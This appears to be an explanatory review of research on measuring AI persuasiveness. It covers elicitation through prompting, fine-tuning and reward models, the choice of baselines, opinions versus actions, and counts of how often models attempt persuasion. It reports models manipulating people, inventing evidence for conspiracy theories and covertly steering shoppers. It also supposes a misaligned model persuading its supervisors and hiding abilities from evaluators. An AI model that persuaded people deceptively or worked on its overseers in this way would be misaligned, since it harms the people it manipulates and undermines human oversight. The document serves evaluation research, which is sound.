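# Measuring how persuasive an AI model can be made through prompting, fine-tuning and personalization

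## Why ordinary tests can understate how persuasive an AI model is

Research on AI persuasion measures how far a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people think or do. In a typical experiment, volunteers talk with a model about a contested question, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't talk with it. Universities, AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these experiments, partly to learn whether a model could help someone swing an election or commit fraud, or could itself sway the people supervising it.

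Most of the experiments test a model more or less as released. A well-funded campaign or an AI system with its own aims would have no reason to stop there. Either could try many instructions and keep the best, train the model on conversations that persuaded people, discard its weaker replies, and give it facts about the person it is talking to. Measuring how much difference this makes takes a different kind of test from measuring how persuasive the model is on release.

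### The standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is a good example of the basic design. In its three studies, 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote a few sentences to show they were willing to write, then received a position on one randomly chosen issue, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated the position from 0 to 100 on three questions (do you support it, is it a bad idea, would it have good consequences), with the researchers reversing the scores for the second, and explained their view in writing.

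A computer then assigned them to groups at random. In the treatment group, a model instructed to persuade them started the conversation, which had to last between 2 and 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. Most people in the control group chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as dogs or e-books, and some in the first study read a non-political text instead. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

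The person whose opinion or action the model tries to change is the persuadee. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

persuasive effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

The unit is the percentage point (pp), here one point on the 0–100 scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who argued with the model end at 61 on average and people who chatted about dogs end at 52. The effect is 9 pp. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or a few people may have moved by much more, so the effect does not mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides.

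The control group is needed because people's ratings can change without any persuasion. They may have thought more about the question before answering it again, or clicked carelessly the first time. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people and the same such changes on average, so the difference between the groups shows what the persuasive conversation added. This comparison cannot rule out that people report more agreement out of politeness just after hearing an argument. But Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42% of one model's effect remained, which is hard to explain by politeness alone.

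The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts each participation, and the number of different people was 42,357. The control groups in the later studies were also small, with 1,436 people in the second and 1,074 in the third. Every condition in the third study is compared with the same control group, so if that group was unusual by chance, all the estimated effects would shift up or down together and their ranking would stay the same.

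The design is useful because the researchers randomized how the model argued as well as whether it argued at all. They randomly assigned which model a person talked to, which of eight persuasion instructions it had, whether it had any information about the person and, in the later studies, whether they had optimized it for persuasion. This let them compare plain and heavily optimized versions of a model on the same issues with similar people.

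### Default behavior, elicitation and the methods for it

A model's default behavior is what it does as released, when nobody has tried to make it more persuasive. Elicitation is deliberate effort to bring out the most it can do. The elicited maximum is the largest persuasive effect reached with a stated amount of effort, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that maximum and a named baseline. A maximum is hard to interpret without knowing the effort behind it, and a gap can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline.

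Prompting takes the fewest resources. It changes the written instructions a model receives before the conversation, but not the model itself. Post-training changes the model, and includes any training after its initial training on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of post-training, the model learns to imitate chosen examples, in this case conversations that changed people's views more than expected.

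In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces replies, receives a score for them, and shifts towards whatever scored well, so it needs no examples to copy. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used RL to raise the persuasion gains of small models in test environments they built from records of people persuading people. The score can include more than persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an earlier system that was also scored on emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition.

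A reward model is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. In its simplest use, best-of-k selection, the persuading model writes k candidate replies and the persuadee sees only the one with the highest predicted score. Personalization means giving either model information about the persuadee, such as their age, political party or the reasons they gave for an opinion.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should put in about as much prompting, training and computing time as a motivated bad actor would. It adds that some further improvement will always be possible, so the work has no natural stopping point.

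### Why the measured maximum is a lower bound

The reason is short enough to write down. Fix a model, an audience, a set of issues and an outcome. Let E(m) be the true persuasive effect of using method m, let T be the methods that the evaluators tried, and let A be all the methods that anyone could try. Since T is a part of A,

largest E(m) in T ≤ largest E(m) in A

Trying more methods can bring the measured persuasiveness closer to the most persuasive the model can be made. It can't show that the two are equal, because there may be a better method that nobody has thought of.

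Tests have understated what a model can do in practice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that organizes its work and connects it to tools. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

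Nothing in persuasion research looks that dramatic. In the *Science* study, the best combination was roughly twice as persuasive as a bare instruction. This may be partly because a hacking program can fail and try again, while nobody can reset a person and start persuading them afresh. But smaller surprises of this kind do occur. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size and differed only in post-training. The later one was 3.5 pp more persuasive in a direct comparison, so the August result would have understated how persuasive GPT-4o could become with further training.

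The same researchers call their result for reward models a likely lower bound, because their reward model chose only among replies written under one persuasion strategy at a time. They did not try letting it choose across strategies, which would have given it more varied candidates.

The inequality holds for true effects, but experiments give only noisy estimates of them. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, a bias known as the winner's curse. A reported maximum can therefore exceed the true effect of the method that produced it, even when a better method remains untested. The winner's curse overstates how persuasive the model can be made, while missing the better method understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

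Researchers disagree about how to account for abilities that tests fail to elicit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin above it. Barnett and Thiergart agree about the lower bound but doubt the margin, because nobody knows how large it has to be. They argue that the answer depends on the threat. For human misuse, an evaluator only has to elicit more from the model than the people who might misuse it can. An evaluator with more access and skill than a given attacker could treat the highest result as a working upper bound for that attacker, though Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit, so test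 results would not provide an upper bound in that case.

Unlike hacking, persuasion may have a ceiling set by the audience. Some theories of communication hold that people can be persuaded only so far, no matter who is persuading them. If these theories are right, the measured maximum may already be close to the true one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open, because their experiments were not designed to find such a limit.

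### Four baselines that are easy to confuse

"Elicitation doubled the effect" and "elicitation added two-thirds" can both be fair descriptions of the same experiment. The *Science* study shows how.

| Baseline | What the model has to do | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant in ordinary use | Answer questions, with no side to argue | No such group in the study |
| A model simply told to persuade | Argue for a position, with no strategy given | 8.34 pp |
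| The average of all conditions tested | Argue for a position, by whatever mix of methods the researchers chose | 9.4 pp |
| The best condition found | Argue for a position, with the strongest combination of methods | 15.9 pp |

The best condition beats the bare instruction by about 7.6 pp, or 91%, and the average condition by 6.5 pp, or 69%. The second comparison is the one the paper reports. Neither is quite the elicitation gap of a single model. The bare instruction's 8.34 pp is an average over all the models, including very small ones, so part of the 7.6 pp comes from choosing a better model and not from getting more out of the same one. Isolating the elicitation gap requires comparing the same model under both conditions.

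The average condition also has a weakness, because it depends on which strategies the researchers chose to test. Several of the eight did worse than the bare instruction. If the researchers had left those out, the average would have risen and the gap would have shrunk, with no change in any model.

The first row is the one readers most often fill in by mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues use the label "Base" for models without persuasion-specific training, but all of those models were still instructed to persuade, so they don't represent the ordinary chatbot. The control conversations don't represent it either, because they were about pets and phones, while an ordinary user may well ask a chatbot about carbon emissions.

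It is also unsafe to assume that an assistant with no assigned side has no effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite evidence that everyday exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. Such an assistant might shift some people one way and some the other, and an average over a politically balanced set of issues could hide these shifts completely. Measuring them would require another group of participants, who discuss the assigned issue with a model that has not been told to take a side.

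Whether elicitation seems to work at all can depend on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks on public policy, finance and health. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics and was told not to deceive. A third group read information cards instead of talking with an AI.

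On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the manipulative tactics when it was ordered to use them, against 8.8% when it was only given a goal. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In the health task, people who talked with the model that had only the goal were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards.

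The cards were also one-sided, so reading them had some persuasive effect too. Results from Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate how much the comparison group can matter. A conversation with GPT-4.5 had an effect of about 10.5 pp compared with the non-political control group, but only 3.6 pp compared with people who had read a single 200-word argument by the same model. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of how persuasive the model is.

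### What the maximum is good for, and why it may mislead

The typical effect is the right measure for the combined influence of chatbots on the hundreds of millions of people who talk to them every week, mostly without anyone trying to make the conversation more persuasive. But a developer deciding what safeguards a model needs should consider the maximum effect, because a few users will try hard to achieve it. For example, a company might require extra protection for any model with an effect above 12 percentage points. It would release the model without that protection if it used the average condition in the *Science* study, but not if it used the best condition.

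*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that if a company skips elicitation and releases a model widely, someone may later find a technique that shows the safeguards were too weak all along. If anyone can download the model, the company cannot then take it back.

A maximum reached in a laboratory could also exaggerate the danger. Paid volunteers sit through conversations that most people would leave, and the effects fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an immediate effect of 12.9 percentage points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months. The strongest conditions may also be the least realistic, because the most persuasive conversations are long and dense with facts, and people may avoid these when nobody is paying them.

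Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects measured on crd-workers correlate strongly with effects measured on nationally representative samples, and they infer that the relative strength of different methods should carry over even if the absolute sizes do not. If so, the ratio between two conditions is more trustworthy than either number alone. But this evidence compares one kind of survey with another, so it doesn't settle whether the ratios hold outside surveys. Real-world conditions could also favor the persuader in ways that a single short session with a stranger doesn't capture. The largest effect elicited in an experiment is a lower bound on how persuasive the model can be, and only for people like the participants, on the day of the experiment. Estimating the effect on votes or donations requires separate evidence on how many people would ever have such a conversation and how long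 the change would last.

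## Choosing the actor to imitate and the outcome to maximize

An evaluator looking for the largest persuasive effect has to decide which actor to imitate. A student with a chatbot subscription and the company that runs the chatbot can both tell it to persuade people, but only the company can retrain it on millions of past conversations. The evaluator also has to decide which outcome to maximize, because the best way to get people to agree with a petition may not be the best way to get them to sign it.

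### Four actors and the methods each one justifies

| Actor | What it has | What a test should include |
|---|---|---|
| A user of someone else's model | Written instructions, a choice of models, whatever it knows about the persuadee | Many different prompts, with personal details typed in by hand |
| A group with open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) and paid participants | Control of the model, and conversations with opinions measured before and after | Prompting, SFT, RL, and a reward model with best-of-k selection |
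| A developer or platform | The strongest models, user records, logs of what people said and then did | All of those methods with far more data, plus personalization from user records |
| A misaligned model | Its own abilities, and any user data it can reach | The best result from every method, plus tests in which nobody prescribes its tactics |

An organized group's advantage over a lone user comes more from data than from access to the model. SFT requires control of the model, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not use it on many of the closed models in the *Science* study. But they built their reward model through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and used it to choose among replies from both closed and open models. A paying customer with enough examples could do the same. The researchers had 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. At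 £12 an hour, a typical rate in these experiments, and assuming 15 minutes per person, that many conversations would cost about £170,000 in participants' pay, which a political party could afford but most individuals could not.

The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share such data with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their experiments with expert human persuaders and withheld the rest, citing the personal data in the transcripts and the risk that someone could train a persuasion model on transcripts marked with their effects. If a dataset like this leaked, a test that imitates a lone user would have to include the methods that need it, which the test can now leave out.

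An organized group does not need a top model either. Using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Safeguards in the largest commercial models would not stop a group that uses a small open model instead.

A platform can learn what works without paying anyone, because it sees what its users go on to buy or click. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) imitated an online shop in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalog, and randomly chose one in five of the books to be sponsored, without telling most of the participants. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, about what chance would produce.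 When a chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one. The researchers used five leading models and found no significant differences between them.

That 61.2% came from prompting alone, so it is a low estimate of what a platform could do with its own training and records. Salvi and colleagues also chose the sponsored books at random, and they point out that a real advertiser would match products to people's tastes.

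Some actors also have to avoid being caught. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide what they were doing, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and the share who noticed any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. When people instead saw a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on the books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%. An evaluator should therefore say whether the imagined actor needs to go unnoticed, because concealment lowered the maximum a shop could reach in this experiment.

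### Why instructing a model is an imperfect stand-in

A misaligned model is the hardest of the four actors to imitate because it would need no instruction to persuade. In most experiments, the researchers choose the person, the issue, the goal and when the conversation starts. A model with its own aim could choose all of these. It could wait for a user who already half agreed, give up on one who didn't, or spread an argument over weeks of unrelated requests. It can't do any of this in a single assigned conversation, which is one reason to expect such tests to understate the danger.

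An instruction can also raise a model's score by prompting effort or tactics that the model would never have used on its own. A high score then shows what the model can do when told to, which is useful for judging misuse by people, but it is weak evidence that the model would try to persuade anyone without being told to.

Akbulut and colleagues checked which of the manipulative tactics they had prescribed were correlated with changed minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade less, while those in which the model maligned other people or made the persuadee doubt their surroundings tended to persuade more. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so they are only suggestive. But if some of the prescribed tactics backfire, the experiment partly measures how well the researchers chose them.

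Giving the model a goal and letting it choose its tactics is closer to the case of a misaligned system than prescribing the tactics. But Akbulut and colleagues also told the goal-only version not to deceive anyone, and a misaligned system might ignore such a rule. In the finance task, the version with prescribed tactics strengthened the existing leanings of more people than the goal-only version did, although the two were about equally good at reversing them. An evaluator concerned with misalignment therefore has good reason to run both versions and report the higher result.

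For a misaligned model, the most important outcome might be whether a supervisor approves a request or overlooks a warning. Petitions and book choices are distant proxies for that.

### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same people. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, a model tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A control group instead talked with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

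Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation. To count as having signed, they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and press the button. Talking with the model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study used newer models, strategies designed to produce action and a slightly different set of petitions, so it is unclear what made the effect larger.

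Effects could differ widely even between two actions in the same study. In the second study, participants also decided where 25p of charity money should go. The conversations that increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points increased the share who gave the money to the petition's organization by only 6.1 points.

The second study compared eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts about the issue had worked best on opinions in the *Science* study, probably because it fills the conversation with claims. In the second study, it again ranked among the best strategies for increasing support, but it was the weakest of the eight for signing, at +16.2 pp. A combined strategy, which let the model draw on any of the other seven, increased signing the most, at +23.7 pp. Helping people plan when and how to act came next at +21.2 pp, followed by leading them through a series of growing commitments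 at +20.6 pp.

The strategies also differed far less in their effect on signing than on opinions. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, but their effects on support ranged from 0.02 standard deviations, which is almost no change, to 0.25 (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's initial ratings were).

One possible explanation is that the changes in opinion and the added signatures came from different people. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Facts may help more in persuading doubters than in getting supporters to sign. If this is right, the elicited maximum for signing depends heavily on the share of supporters in the sample.

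### How much a correlation over 8 or 15 points can establish

The researchers also tested whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was r = 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and r = 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and neither result is distinguishable from zero.

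These correlations are uncertain despite the thousands of participants, because each condition supplies only one data point. The first correlation is based on 15 points and the second on 8. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both intervals include zero and moderately strong positive correlations. The data do make it unlikely that ranking the conditions by their effect on opinions would give almost the same order as ranking them by their effect on action.

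Random error in each point also pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second study, the test of whether the strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected if all eight were equally effective. So about a third of the variance between their measured effects is probably noise. That would shrink a perfect correlation to about 0.83, and noise in the opinion ratings would shrink it further. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

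In conditions where people said they had learned more, support for the petition rose more (r = 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), but signing did not (r = −0.15 and −0.16). The strong correlation between learning and support suggests that the same few data points could also have revealed a strong link between opinions and signing. This is only partly reassuring, because people reported both their learning and their support after a conversation, and someone who felt convinced may have given high ratings to both.

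Comparing the information strategy directly with the others gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned strategies at random. In the first study, information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 pp). In the second study, information increased signing by 16 pp, compared with an average of 20 pp for the other strategies. The researchers planned this second comparison in advance, so it is more trustworthy than the gap between the best and worst of eight strategies.

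Every persuading model in these studies had instructions to get the petition signed, so the changes in opinion were a by-product. Models told only to change opinions might produce a different pattern. The results support the conclusion that opinions are a poor guide to action in this setting, but 23 data points are too few to show that the two are uncorrelated.

Other experiments also suggest that AI persuasion can change one outcome without changing another. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found that talking with the AI made people more willing to sign a petition than reading information cards did, but they detected no difference in donations. In finance, more people staked bonus money on their investment plan after talking with the AI, with no detectable difference in how many asked to see an adviser. In the health task, opinions changed but neither action did.

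A shop that earns money when people choose a sponsored book would maximize a different outcome from a shop that earns money when they keep it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, participants could swap the book they had chosen for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between any of the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people whom the AI had steered valued their choice as much as anyone else. But the choice may have meant little to most participants, since a clear majority took the dollar even though the average price in the catalog was $7.40. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of several percentage points.

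### A donation experiment with a strategy chosen for action

Hackenburg and colleagues took these results into account when they compared AI with expert humans. In three experiments on policy opinions, they gave the AI the information strategy. In the fourth, where the goal was to raise money for Save the Children, they instead had the AI explain concretely what one person's contribution would achieve, a strategy from the petition study.

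Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. A control group had a non-political conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0 pp). The fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pp.

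The AI outperformed the fundraisers partly because more people gave (6.0 pp more) and partly because those who gave donated a larger share of their bonus (12.9 pp more). The 21.3 pp figure does not mean 21 more donors in every 100 people.

The experiment shows that a brief conversation can have a large immediate effect on real giving, although the effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. It can't show that choosing a strategy for its effect on action increased the effect, because it didn't compare the chosen strategy with the information strategy or any other. The chosen strategy had not been among the top three for signing in the petition study. So 21.3 pp is the effect of one good condition, and the elicited maximum for donations could be higher.

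A looser comparison suggests that the model's goal matters. In the first petition study, a model spent the conversation asking participants for a signature, and they could then donate part of a bonus. Their donations rose by 4.9 pp of the bonus. The charities, models and bonuses differed between the studies, so the exact ratio isn't very informative, but 4.9 pp shouldn't be taken as the most an AI could do for a fundraiser.

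### How tuning on opinions picks the wrong condition

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many extra signatures a model could collect, but tunes it on opinion ratings because they are easier to gather. This example is invented, though its pattern resembles the one in the petition study.

| Strategy | Effect on opinion | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 11 pp | 16 pp |
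| Planning when to act | 6 pp | 21 pp |
| A mixture | 9 pp | 24 pp |

The evaluator chooses presenting facts as the strategy, measures signing with that strategy alone, and reports a maximum effect of 16 percentage points. The model could have reached 24 points, which would mean 800 more signatures among 10,000 people.

The general rule is simple. Let b(c) be the effect of condition c on action, and let c* be the condition that does best on opinions. Then

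shortfall = largest b(c) − b(c*)

If opinions didn't predict action, choosing by opinions would be the same as picking a condition at random. The expected shortfall would then be the best effect minus the average effect, which in the second petition study is 23.7 − 19.7 = 4.0 percentage points. An evaluator who chose the information strategy would have fallen 7.5 points short. Both figures are probably somewhat too high because of the winner's curse.

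More elaborate elicitation does not remove the error. The reward model in the *Science* study learned from changes in opinion, so it favored replies it predicted would change opinions. The resulting gains in persuasion are not evidence that it would produce more signatures or donations.

The remedy is to tune on the outcome that the final claim will be about. This can be expensive, because a useful comparison usually needs more participants when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as signing, than when it is a 0–100 rating. An evaluator who can't afford to test every condition's effect on action could test a varied shortlist that includes some strategies that did poorly on opinions.

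### Conversation or a single message

The largest effect an actor can achieve also depends on how it can reach people. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 pp, or 52%, more persuasive than a 200-word argument written by the model. With GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 2.94 pp, or 41%. These figures imply that the message alone, which takes about a minute to read, had an effect of about 7 pp in each case, around two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

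The comparison doesn't isolate the value of going back and forth, because the conversations also gave the model more time and far more words. This hardly matters for finding a maximum, because an actor who can get people into a conversation gets all three advantages. The single message is the right test for an actor who can only buy advertisements or send leaflets, since they have none of these advantages.

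A model that poses as a human over text message would have to write at a human pace. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the message length and response time of elite debaters, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points.

A chat window does little to change people's choices unless the model is set up to persuade. In one condition of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues had the chatbot list sponsored books first but describe every book neutrally. In that condition, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

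## Making sure the model is trying to persuade

Setting a model up to persuade doesn't guarantee that it will try. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a low score may mean that the model argued as well as it could and failed, or that it declined, gave a balanced overview, or made a weaker case than it could have. An evaluator who confuses these may report a refusal as a lack of ability. That is a serious mistake in a risk assessment, because the refusal can disappear when the request is reworded or a new version is released.

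The average result of an experiment combines conversations in which the model tries with conversations in which it doesn't:

measured effect = a × (effect when the model tries) + (1 − a) × (effect when it doesn't)

The measured effect depends on a, the share of conversations in which the model tries to persuade, as well as on how persuasive it is when it tries. If a model tries in half of its conversations, moves people by 12 points when it does, and otherwise has no effect, the measured effect is 6 points. A model that always tries but moves people by only 6 points would get the same result. The effect when a model doesn't try can also be negative, since a model that won't argue for a claim may argue against it.

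### Counting attempts

Measuring how often a model tries to persuade requires counting attempts separately from successes. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). The model under study talks with a copy of GPT-4o that plays a person who doubts some statement. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages seems meant to change the person's beliefs or intended actions, and a smaller model checks for refusals. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. Because no human takes part, the test can cover topics on which it would be unethical to persuade volunteers, but it can't show whether any of the attempts would have worked.

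APE classifies each reply as an attempt, a refusal, or neither. Checking only for refusals would miss the replies that are neither. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, often responded to instructions to promote a harmful act by discussing something related but legal, such as a police sting operation, and never refused.

Ordinary safety tests are also a poor guide to whether a model will try to persuade. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but when told to talk someone else into those same acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

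Three of the researchers labeled a sample of messages by hand, and the automated judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, or 77% on the most harmful topics. They had picked a sample with many borderline messages and no outright refusals, so agreement in normal use is probably higher. When five models judged the same GPT-4o conversations on the most harmful topics, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65% depending on the judge, so a gap of a few points between two models' attempt rates means little.

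A bigger limitation is that the count barely measures how hard the model tries. Kowal and colleagues instructed models to persuade at a set intensity and asked the judge to identify that intensity. For GPT-4o's messages, the judge was right 86% of the time with a yes-or-no scale, 58% with three levels, and 2% with a hundred. Some of the errors may arise because the persuading model can't adjust its intensity that finely. Either way, an attempt count can detect a model that doesn't argue, but not one that argues with less effort than it could. Attempts also became less common over ten turns as conversations drifted off the topic, so a count based on the first reply can overstate how often a model tries to persuade in a long conversation.

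### Refusals vary by topic, release and settings

All the models in the 2025 test argued for harmless facts and opinions every time, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. On the most harmful topics, such as human trafficking and torture, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused, while Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always complied.

Some newer models are less willing to persuade on harmful topics, and others are more willing. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with only 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still declined to argue for conspiracy theories only 15 to 20% of the time. Open-weight models are at least as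 willing to argue for them. Four that Mutalib Begmuratov tested in a five-week course project argued for between 85% and 100% of 100 conspiracy statements.

A model's settings can change how often it attempts persuasion as much as a new release does. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the most harmful topics when set to reason briefly before answering, but on only about 25% when set to reason at length. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Cutting two sentences from Gemini's instructions lowered its rate to 75%. An attempt rate measured in one setup may therefore not apply to a persuasion score measured in another, so it is safer to count attempts in the transcripts of the persuasion experiment itself.

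### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and participants rated their belief again afterwards. The researchers applied the APE judge to the model's first substantive reply to decide whether the model had tried to persuade.

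The experiment had no control group, so the results are before-and-after changes, not persuasive effects in the strict sense. Earlier experiments of this type found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, which makes it easier to attribute these changes to persuasion. The table covers only conversations in which the model had instructions to promote the theory. Claims count as false if an automated fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

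| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be truthful (Study 3) | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
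| GPT-5.2 (Study 4) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that almost never refuses. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference of about 1.5 points is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). But large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth, with 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Everyone who heard arguments for their theory then had a corrective conversation about the AI's false claims, and their belief ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start.

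In Study 2, the standard GPT-4o tried to promote conspiracy theories just as often as the version without safeguards. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it promoted them and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it debunked them. The 1.7-point difference between the two versions in promoting theories could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9), and it comes from two samples that the researchers recruited separately. GPT-4o's safeguards hardly ever took effect, so they hid little or none of its ability to promote conspiracy theories in this study.

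### What an instruction to be truthful changed

The instructions in Studies 1 and 2 allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before, but promoting conspiracy theories now raised it by only 4.6 points.

There were two reasons for the fall. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining 85% the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

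0.85 × 7.6 + 0.15 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3

which is close to the measured 4.6. The total fall was about 7 points, and weaker persuasion in the conversations where the model did try accounts for about 4 of them. Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the model not complying, but on these figures non-compliance explains less than half of it. Even that share could be too high. If the model balked mainly at the least plausible theories, the theories it did argue for were the easier ones, and its arguments lost more force than the 64% suggests.

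An evaluator who counted only refusals and non-attempts in Study 3 would have missed the larger part of the problem. The model was trying to persuade, by the APE definition, but under a restriction that made it less persuasive. This is also a reason to be careful with instructions that seem harmless. Telling a model to be truthful has little effect on its persuasiveness when the evidence favors its side but reduces it a lot when the evidence doesn't, so a test of how well a model could mislead people should not include that instruction. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 (publish its analysis plan in advance), though they reused the plan from Study 2.

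Study 4 tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. Three promoted conspiracy theories effectively. The fourth, GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. The other three had larger effects than GPT-4o, but it's unclear how much of the increase came from better models. The participants were also about ten years younger on average than those in the first two studies, and the models wrote about twice as much.

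GPT-5.2's score of −14.0 would be badly misleading as a measure of ability. The model moved people slightly further than GPT-4o did in Studies 1 and 2, but in the opposite direction. How far it could raise belief if it complied consistently is unknown. The few conversations in which it did comply can't settle this, because they were selected by the model's own behavior rather than at random.

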